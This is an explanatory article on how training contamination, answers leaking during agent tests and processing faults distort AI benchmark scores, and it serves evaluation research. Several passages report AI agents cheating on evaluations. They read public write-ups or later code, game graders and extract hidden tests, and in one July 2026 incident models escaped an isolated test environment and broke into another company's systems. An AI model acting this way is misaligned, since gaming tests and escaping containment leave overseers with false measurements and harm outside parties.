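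WSI-Bench, a widely used training set, included 92.3% of the patients in the SlideBench-VQA-TCGA benchmark, all of those in the WSI-VQA benchmark, and 83.1% of those in its own test set. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets had no patients in common, but every test patient came from a hospital that also appeared in training. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and simple classifiers could identify the hospital from two standard image representations with average AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. A model could therefore use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, much as a safety classifier can use the dataset as a clue to whether an example is harmful.

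Zhang and colleagues note that the highest published scores come from models with heavy patient overlap. But the pattern is loose. On SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no patient overlap, while PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% overlap.

To control for differences between models and benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested one model, WSI-LLaVA, on patients in SlideBench-VQA-TCGA who had appeared in its training data and on patients who had not. In all four comparisons, it scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the patients from its training data. But the groups of new patients had only 14 to 58 results each. Even if all the results were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 7 to 14 points, larger than the differences. The four comparisons also overlap, since one covers uterine cancer and another covers uterine and colon cancer together, so their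 agreement adds less support than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

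## How much prior exposure raises a score

The tissue-slide researchers compared a model's accuracy on patients from its training data with its accuracy on new patients. If evaluators know which test items a model has seen, they can compare its accuracy on seen and unseen items to roughly estimate how much the exposure raised its overall score.

### The mixture formula

Suppose a share *c* of a benchmark's items were in the training data. The model's accuracy is *m* on those items and *a* on the rest. Its score on the whole benchmark is

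$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)a + cm$$

If 20% of the items were exposed, and the model gets 90% of those and 60% of the others right, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%. It scores 60% on the clean items alone, so the exposure seems to have added 6 points. In general, if *c* is the share of items exposed, *m* is the model's accuracy on them, and *a* is its accuracy on the clean items, the gain is *c*(*m* − *a*). The gain cannot be more than *c*(1 − *a*), which is 8 points here.

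This estimate is correct only if the exposed items were as hard as the clean ones. Suppose the exposed items were well-known, easy questions, and the model would have got 80% of them right without exposure. Its overall score would then have been 64%, so the exposure added only 2 points.

The formula also leaves out how often the model saw each item. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped. The gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had apparently memorised the solutions word for word. Training on additional fresh text also weakened the effect. These models had at most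 344 million parameters, and the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, so 100 copies is not a safe threshold for commercial models.

How much exposure raises a score also depends on whether the model saw the answers. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) distinguishes exposure to a test's questions alone from exposure to the questions with their answers. The mixture formula includes both kinds of exposure in *c*.

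The most serious omission is transfer, where training on some test items also raises accuracy on the others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports an experiment with Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Training on half of MuSR raised the model's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half. Accuracy rose by more than 21 points even on the items the model had not seen, but the mixture formula would give a gain of only 0.3 points.

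Training on some of a benchmark's items can raise scores on the rest, by an amount that varies a lot between benchmarks. On MBPP, a programming test, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy on that half by 16.6 points. Accuracy on the other half rose by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

The same researchers tried a lower level of exposure, based on how often they had found reworded MBPP items in Olmo's real training data. Each exposed MuSR item had four reworded versions among 10,000 training examples. By the end of training, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on unexposed items than models trained on clean data. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the clean-data model got worse late in training.

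Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what people conclude from the score. Olmo had become better at the kind of question in MuSR, but its accuracy on a related test of detective stories did not rise, which suggests that its general reasoning had not improved much. That evidence is weak because Olmo's answers on that test were barely better than guesses.

### Why finding an overlap does not show its effect

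Contamination searches usually report how many test items have a match in the training data. At best this gives *c*, and the figure is too low if the search misses reworded items. The effect on the score also depends on how the model would have done on those items without exposure, which a search doesn't measure. The model may have learned nothing from seeing a question once, or it may have been able to answer it anyway. Even a model that recites the reference answer word for word might have solved the problem without having seen that answer.

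To measure how the reworded GPQA questions affected Soofi S, the developers would have needed a second model, trained the same way but without the leaked questions.

### LeakScale's controlled experiment

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) trained pairs of models to make this comparison. The test had 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task leaves out one value, such as a threshold, and offers the model four options. The right option depends on a private list that links each task's key to a value, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. Software ran all four versions of every task in advance and kept the task only if one option passed all the hidden checks and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

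For each language, Singh trained two versions of Mistral 7B and two of Gemma 4 31B, both open-weight models. One version of each model learned the private values for half of the tasks, the other learned the values for the remaining half, and both trained on the same unrelated material. For every task, one version of each model had seen the answer and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the results.

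| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 2.78 to 3.66 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 5.71 to 8.68 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 9.85 to 11.47 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 2.97 to 5.56 |

Exposure clearly caused the gains. If 20% of a benchmark's items gained this much, the overall score would rise by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

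The gains are small considering that each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. But Singh also scaled down the changes that training had made to the models, by factors of 0.28 to 0.44, before testing them. The size of the gains depends partly on that scaling, so they are a poor guide to what 64 repetitions would do elsewhere.

The gains also persisted when Singh changed the tasks. They were 3.21 to 10.31 points after rewording and 2.80 to 5.60 points after renaming the database columns or data fields. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording removed the gain, but LeakScale's tasks kept the same key in every version, so a model that had learned which value went with a key could still use it. A reworded question in an ordinary benchmark has no such key.

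LeakScale also differs from most benchmarks because skill does not help. A capable model that hasn't seen the list still scores 25%, and learning some of the values cannot help with the rest, so the transfer found with MuSR cannot occur here. Singh also cautions that the exposure came from fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), not web text, and that only one version was trained for each half of the tasks, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

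The experiment shows that exposure can raise a score and how much it did so in these models. It doesn't show whether a model with secret training data was exposed, or how much any exposure raised its score.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark that developers dropped partly because of exposure. It has 500 programming tasks, each based on an issue (usually a bug report) from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. The reference answer, known as the gold patch, is the fix that the project's programmers accepted.

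According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for tracking the Medium level of "Model Autonomy" risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A misleading score could therefore have made a model seem more or less able to act on its own than it was.

The initial concern about SWE-bench was that its scores were too low. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, mainly because the descriptions were too vague or the tests could reject correct fixes. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original tasks and solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new version. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not just due to easier tasks. When it announced the new version, OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably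 seen some of the tasks.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and exposure in training. Exposure raised the score, while the faulty tests lowered it.

To check the tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that o3 often failed. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels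 the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%.

Exposure can help a model pass a faulty test, because a model that has memorized the gold patch can reproduce the names the tests expect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

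If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. That figure is rough, since some of the details may have been guesses and memory may have helped with other tasks. The model could also have learned about `edit_only`, which is part of Django's later history, from release notes without any exposure to the benchmark.

When faulty tests and prior exposure occur together, a model's score can understate its skill and still give it an unfair advantage over other models. Suppose two models each write correct fixes for 80% of tasks, but faulty tests reject some of those fixes and lower both scores to 70%. If one model has memorized enough gold patches to raise its score to 76%, it looks better than the other, though they are equally skilled and its score is still too low.

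### Evidence that models had seen the tasks

OpenAI also looked for signs of exposure in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details that the target had not been given. One judge model rated how much new information the target revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

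All three models reproduced parts of gold patches or task descriptions for certain tasks, though some of the published examples are much stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 wrote the correct fix after a hint that the program should not query the database when the username is missing, but a good programmer could work that out from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames.

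The examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen at least some of the material. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, or compare scores on those tasks with scores on the rest, so the mixture formula cannot be applied.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review assisted by AI agents found 200. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

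The second audit also found faults that raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A score can therefore overstate what a model can do even if the model had no prior exposure to the benchmark.

### Estimating the effect when training data are secret

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the test items, so they have to rely on indirect methods.

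One method is to ask the model what it remembers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code. Every model they tested produced details it had not been given for more than 65% of the tasks, and details of the gold patch or hidden tests for more than 18%. Such recall can establish that a model was exposed, but not how much the exposure raised its score. A model that recalls nothing may also have been exposed. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that developers can conceal contamination in reasoning models from detection methods.

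Another method is to remove suspect tasks and recalculate the score. In *BenchChecker* (2026), this lowered the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%, and on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, by up to 55.9%. These are relative falls, so an 11.8% fall would take a score of 75% to about 66%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic also screened three versions of SWE-bench for memorised answers when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left out the tasks it flagged. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model's results held up however strict the filter was.

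The fall in a score after filtering equals *c*(*m* − *a*), so it has the same weakness as the mixture formula. If the flagged tasks are easier than the rest, the score falls even if exposure had no effect. If the filter misses memorised tasks, the remaining score is still inflated.

### Disguised tasks

Chen and colleagues also disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions throughout each project, reordering the code and rewriting the parts nearest the bug. They then checked that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

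| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which was most of the drop. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0 points.

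New names could simply make code harder to understand. In one example, a class called `QuerySet`, whose name describes what it holds, becomes `LedgerSuite`. To test for this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that people created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This supports the view that the disguise removes familiarity without making tasks much harder, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A similar drop on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could mask a drop that small.

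Disguising the names also keeps models from using knowledge they gained legitimately. A model may know Django's file names from years of public code and tutorials, just as a professional programmer would. The drops in score therefore measure how much the models rely on familiar names, however they learned them.

Testing a model on tasks newer than the model is the best protection against exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the model's score on older tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the new tasks, but much of that gap could be due to differences in difficulty.

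### Benchmark tasks and matched controls

An earlier study by Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed fixing without showing them the code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from outside it. The difference could reflect memory, but the outside tasks came from other projects, and people had chosen the SWE-bench Verified tasks for their clear descriptions. Comparing benchmark tasks with similar tasks from the same projects deals with difficulty more directly.

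In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with closer controls. They paired each of 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a bug fix outside SWE-bench from the same project. The two fixes in each pair were less than about a year apart and similar in issue length and number of files changed. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read each issue and named up to three files that the accepted fix had probably changed.

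The answer, meaning the name or full path of a file in the gold patch, appeared in 63 of the 199 benchmark issues and 57 of the 199 controls. Since the rates were so close, this leak is common in bug reports generally, not just in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues removed the 98 pairs in which either issue contained the answer. They removed one more pair because its two tasks concerned the same underlying problem, leaving 100.

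| Model | Correct on benchmark tasks | Correct on controls | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 | −7 to 21 |

Both models did better on the benchmark tasks, but both intervals include zero. Both also include gaps of more than 20 points, so the study does not rule out a large advantage. The remaining benchmark issues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the results apply mainly to shorter issues.

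A larger sample would narrow the intervals but would not show what caused a gap. The controls were also public and all dated from before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them too. If it did, the gap would understate the effect of exposure. The gap would be too large, however, if the benchmark's descriptions were clearer than those in the controls.

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how often the models reproduced lines from the accepted fix. Only 42 pairs were suitable, and the automatic scorer was unreliable. In a sample that people checked, it caught one of five real reproductions, and two of the three responses it flagged were false alarms. They drew no conclusion from this part, because few detections from such a scorer would not show that reproduction was rare.

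## Reference answers available to the model during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark in training can still get the reference answers while it takes the test. This is mainly a problem with agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The harness may supply the answers, the test files may contain them, or the agent may find them online.

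New test items do not prevent leaks during the test, because even a private question stops being safe once its answer appears on a page that an agent can reach. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats such a leak as a property of one run, with one model and one harness. The makers of a benchmark therefore can't rule it out for everyone who runs the benchmark later.

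A leaked answer differs from grader gaming, in which a model gets the scoring software to pass work that does not do the task. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by asking whether an action gives the model information about the answer or only changes how the scorer treats an answer already given. Evaluators prevent leaks by isolating the test environment and removing answers from it, and they prevent grader gaming by improving the scoring.

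### Answers supplied by the harness

Some harnesses put worked examples in the prompt, as does one agent in the official code for TAU-bench, a test of customer service tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran this agent on the benchmark's airline tasks and later discovered that its examples included actual test items, so they discarded all of its results. Removing only the leaked items might not have been enough, because a worked example can also help with similar tasks, much as training on half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half.

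This kind of leak is easy to miss because the model answers the prompt it received, as it normally would. Nobody will notice the fault without comparing the prompt with the test items.

A 2026 audit by the research group DebugML found other harnesses that supplied answers, as well as a retrieval error in the harness for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems. The USACO agent that Kapoor and colleagues describe retrieves stored material to help with each new problem. This is fair only if the retrieval excludes the problem the agent is working on, since that problem's own solution would be the closest match.

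The same difficulty affects MLE-bench, where agents compete on machine-learning tasks taken from public competitions. Developers often give these agents a knowledge base built from competition materials, which may include winning solutions to the test tasks. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), developers who build knowledge bases from competition platforms typically do not report whether they excluded the target tasks. Some excluded them by competition name, but that misses later editions of the same competition. Concern about the fairness of these practices was one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard paused new submissions.

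### Answers left in the test files

Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the solver must find a secret string called a flag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses it to test models' cyber skills. CAISI found that agents had got one of the flags from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

Coding benchmarks have a more general version of this problem. In SWE-bench, the copy of a project's code may come with its full version history, including the accepted fix. An agent with access to this history may not benefit from it. CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes to some projects, but never the accepted fix for the bug it was working on.

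The leftover history did affect scores in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI briefly recommended as a replacement. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that the public test environments still contained later versions of the code. This raised the share of tasks solved by up to 6.9% for the affected models.

Gupta and colleagues also compared 66 scores published by model developers with their own results from a single harness. In 61 cases, the published score was within or below the 95% interval of their result. Four of the five scores above the interval were on SWE-Bench Pro. This is consistent with the leak having raised some developers' scores, though other differences between harnesses could also explain it.

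### CAISI's review of its own transcripts

In November 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from its past evaluations. It used language models to search for suspicious runs, and people checked every successful case CAISI reported. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the review, divide the cases into grader gaming and "solution contamination", CAISI's term for answers that reach the model during the test. The percentages are shares of all transcripts for a benchmark, including failed attempts.

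| Benchmark | Solved through solution contamination | Solved through grader gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | at least 0.3% | none listed |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 0.1% | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | none listed | at least 4.8% |

The 0.3% on Cybench comes from four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent used write-ups posted after the original competitions. The 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified comes from two runs by o3, which looked up newer versions of the code. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities, and its much higher figure does not come from leaked answers.

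These rates are averages over several models, so they don't show how unevenly the cases are distributed. The SWE-bench Verified review covered five models on 498 tasks each, or 2,490 runs. Two cases, both from o3, are 0.08% of all runs but 0.4% of o3's, so they raised o3's score by at most 0.4 points and did not affect the other models' scores.

All the rates are lower bounds because the search could miss cases. Several reviewer models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

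Models tried to break the rules much more often than they succeeded. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked for rule-breaking in cyber tests had attempted it at least some of the time.

### Why DebugML found a higher rate on Cybench

DebugML examined 464 successful Cybench runs and found that 16 had used public write-ups. That is 3.4%, more than ten times CAISI's figure.

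Part of the difference comes from the denominators. DebugML divided by successful runs, whereas CAISI divided by all runs, including failed ones, which can't count as successes due to a leaked answer. Four cases at a rate of 0.3% imply that CAISI had roughly 1,100 to 1,600 Cybench transcripts. If only 7% to 10% of those runs succeeded, its rate among successes would also be about 3.4%. If more succeeded, the denominators explain only part of the gap.

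The choice of models probably also affects the rate. CAISI's sample included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and only o3 and GPT-5 used online write-ups to solve challenges. A sample with more models from their generation or later would likely have a higher rate. The two reviews also used different transcripts and detection methods, so neither figure is a general rate for Cybench.

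The rate among successes is more useful for judging how far to trust a Cybench score, because it is the share of a model's apparent successes that are poor evidence of hacking skill. The rate among all runs is the number of percentage points those successes contributed to the score.

### Answers found through web search

Agents that search the web are especially likely to find a test's reference answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on AssistantBench, a test of online research tasks. In each case, the agent had located the answer in either a public copy of the dataset or a research paper.

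In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied the effect on six medical benchmarks. Their main tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, and they could inspect all its searches and page visits. They recorded whether it found a link to a benchmark page, the text of the question, or the question together with its answer.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. The mixture formula for exposed and clean items gives an inflation of about 2.5 points.

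However, the two groups of questions may not have been equally hard. An agent searches longer when a question is difficult, which gives it more chances to find a benchmark page. On the 115 questions where it found the question's text but not the answer, its accuracy was only 62%. If the 507 questions were also harder than average, the leaked answers added more than 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark page (20.8%). But they detected an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers added at most 2.0 points unless the detector missed some. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the agent saw only a link or the question's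 text, and Wang and colleagues found that such exposure does not consistently raise scores.

Cutting off internet access prevents most but not all leaks of this kind. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the isolated environment for a cyber test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, which was running the test with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, first reported that the models had reached an answer key. An independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the scoring system. According to both accounts, the models had also obtained answers in another way during the same runs. The incident shows that isolation can fail, but a single case can't establish how often.

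### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can find information on the web, so evaluators cannot run it offline. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 86.81% with a team of agents. Anthropic corrected the score a month later, after a better search of the transcripts flagged 11 questions that the agents had answered in unintended ways.

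According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The agents then answered eight correctly, and the corrected score was 86.57%. The 0.24-point correction is about a quarter of the score's standard error of about one point.

Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points, more than three times as much. That would have been too harsh, since the agents could evidently answer most of the questions without help. Rerunning the affected questions is the better correction when evaluators have the resources and can remove the leak.

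The improved search flagged three more questions in Anthropic's best single-agent result. Anthropic used the harsher method, marking them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The new score is probably slightly too low. Anthropic did not recheck its other single-agent results, so those may still include a few leaked answers.

Anthropic made a similar correction to its score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. Before publishing the score, it had blocked a list of websites and marked answers from confirmed leaks as wrong. Three more leaks were discovered later, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

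### When a leak decides the result

Frequent leaks do not always change the score much. When Wang and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research on 100 medical exam questions, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks can hardly have added much.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

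| Treatment of flagged runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Leaked answers cannot explain this whole range, because the flagged runs also include other kinds of rule-breaking. But the time horizon estimate can depend heavily on how METR treats a few runs. Long tasks have the most influence on a high time horizon, and discarding the flagged runs left METR with no data for several of these tasks. Counting the runs as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks properly.

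METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The software tests had been meant to inform that judgement, but METR had to base it largely on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress.

Small leaks can also decide a ranking when the leading scores are close. Gupta and colleagues note that the best models tend to solve similar shares of coding tasks, so an advantage of up to 6.9% for some of them could change the order. On Cybench, with one attempt at each of the 40 challenges, a single leaked flag can add 2.5 points. A leak that helped every model equally would not affect the ranking, but some models use leaks more often than others. CAISI's *Background* points out that the comparison then penalises models that follow the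 intent of the instructions more closely.

### When looking something up is part of the task

Programmers and security researchers routinely look things up, and a test that forbids this may underestimate what a model can do in practice. In CAISI's evaluations, models used the internet most often to install software packages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also counts it as legitimate to read documentation or to use a public database of factored numbers in a cryptography challenge.

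CAISI treats information as a leak if it goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the situation that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the manual but cannot look up the fix in a later version of the code, as an agent might during a test, because that version does not exist yet. This standard depends only on whether the test still measures what the evaluators meant it to measure, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that the shortcut was unwanted.

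Looking up the same information can be a leak in one test and legitimate in another. An attacker can search for published code that exploits a known vulnerability, so online access makes a test more realistic when evaluators want to know how much damage a person could do with a model's help. But published code invalidates a test of whether the model can work out an attack by itself. Finding a source that contains the answer does not by itself show a leak. Wang and colleagues gave Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, questions from PubMedQA, which are drawn from medical research papers. It found the answers to 78% of them, but a doctor with the same question would look for the same paper.

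Rules on what models can look up can be too strict as well as too loose. CAISI used to forbid models from looking up any further information about the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench. It now lets them download the source code of the target software, as human researchers would, but not detailed analyses or attack code. Its coding tests now run fully offline, while its cyber tests let models install packages and visit a list of approved websites.

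Evaluators sometimes run the same benchmark under different conditions without knowing it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly recommend either setup, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

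## Processing errors between the test item and the reported number

Faulty software can make an evaluation's result false even when the test items are sound, the labels are correct and no answers have leaked. The software may send the model a different prompt from the one the evaluators intended, fail to read the model's answer, or use a grader that has changed since the last run.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues published a record of such faults in their own work. They were checking whether five safety benchmarks respond to the right things: TruthfulQA, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes), ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements) and XSTest (refusing unsafe requests but not safe ones that resemble them). They ran 200 items from each on two open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They also made three kinds of edits to each item. Format edits changed details such as spacing, wording edits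 paraphrased the item, and content edits changed what it tested, for example by making a toxic statement harmless. They then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{content}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{format}},\ \Delta_{\text{wording}},\ 0.01)}$$

Each Δ is the average size of the change in an item's score, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A high ratio suggests that a benchmark measures content rather than surface details, so a fault that raises the ratio makes the benchmark look better than it is.

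Li and colleagues sorted processing faults into five types: edits that never reach the scorer, answers lost in parsing, scoring that differs from the benchmark's method, margins of error calculated without accounting for paired data, and a statistic that does not suit the benchmark.

### Edits that never reached the scorer

The label-style edits to TruthfulQA and BBQ never reached the models because two separate programs built prompts. Li and colleagues repaired the older program to read the new label style, but the scorer used the newer one, which had the original style hard-coded.

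This fault lowered the measured effect of format edits, which can raise the ratio sharply. Suppose content edits change scores by 0.30, format edits by 0.10 and wording edits not at all, giving a ratio of 3. If the format edits are lost, the ratio becomes 0.30/0.01, or 30.

Other edits failed for different reasons. A rule for restructuring sentences left 57–93% of questions unchanged because it looked for phrases they did not contain. On CrowS-Pairs, five of the six editing methods changed the question, but the scorer read only the answer options. Li and colleagues did not repair this fault and drew no conclusion from their CrowS-Pairs ratios.

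### Answers lost in parsing

Evaluators often use a pattern-matching rule to find the answer in a model's reply. On TruthfulQA, the rule that Li and colleagues used found an answer in only 44% of Qwen's replies, and the program counted the rest as wrong. This lowered Qwen's measured accuracy, which could not exceed 44%. It also distorted the format test. If an edit changed how Qwen phrased an answer, the rule could start or stop finding it, which looked like a change in the model's behaviour.

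An appendix to the paper describes a different rule, under which the program dropped an item from the comparison if the answer to either version was unreadable. Under that rule, unreadable answers would not have counted as changes, so it is unclear how much the fault affected the early format results. Li and colleagues replaced the parser with a comparison of the probabilities the model gave each option, and Qwen scored 48.5%.

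Berriche and colleagues found much larger losses in cybersecurity benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Processing choice | Score | Score with a different choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | Output limit of 5 tokens | 0.3% | 81.4% with 16 tokens |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Output stops at the first line break | 0% | 85.9% with no such stop |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | Reply must match the answer exactly | 0.3% | 80.0% if only its start must match |

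Every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the requests set a token limit below the service's minimum of 16. The reported 0.3% came from the scorer finding a few matching letters in the error messages.

These choices all lowered the score, which would make a model look safer in a test of dangerous capabilities. Lost replies can also make a model look safer in a refusal test, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list twelve faults in their measurements of refusal, six of which made models look safer. They call this the default direction for a broken safety evaluation, but six of twelve faults in one project is weak evidence of a general tendency.

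Parsing errors distort comparisons most when they affect some models more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 66.3% of TruthfulQA answers from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on the knowledge test MMLU, while human graders ranked it below. But the effect can be negligible. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers and rescored the results, and the new rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

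### Scoring that departs from the benchmark's method

Each CrowS-Pairs item contains a more stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. Li and colleagues' original program treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral's accuracy of 99% therefore meant that the model had chosen the more stereotyped sentence almost every time, although the score looked like excellent fairness.

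A scoring fault raised Qwen's score on TruthfulQA. The program loaded a version of the test that lists all the correct options first, which rewards any model that tends to pick early options. In one run, Qwen scored 100%. Li and colleagues then switched to a version with one correct option per question and shuffled the order, which gave a score of 48.5%. The two versions differ in other ways, so option order may not explain the whole drop.

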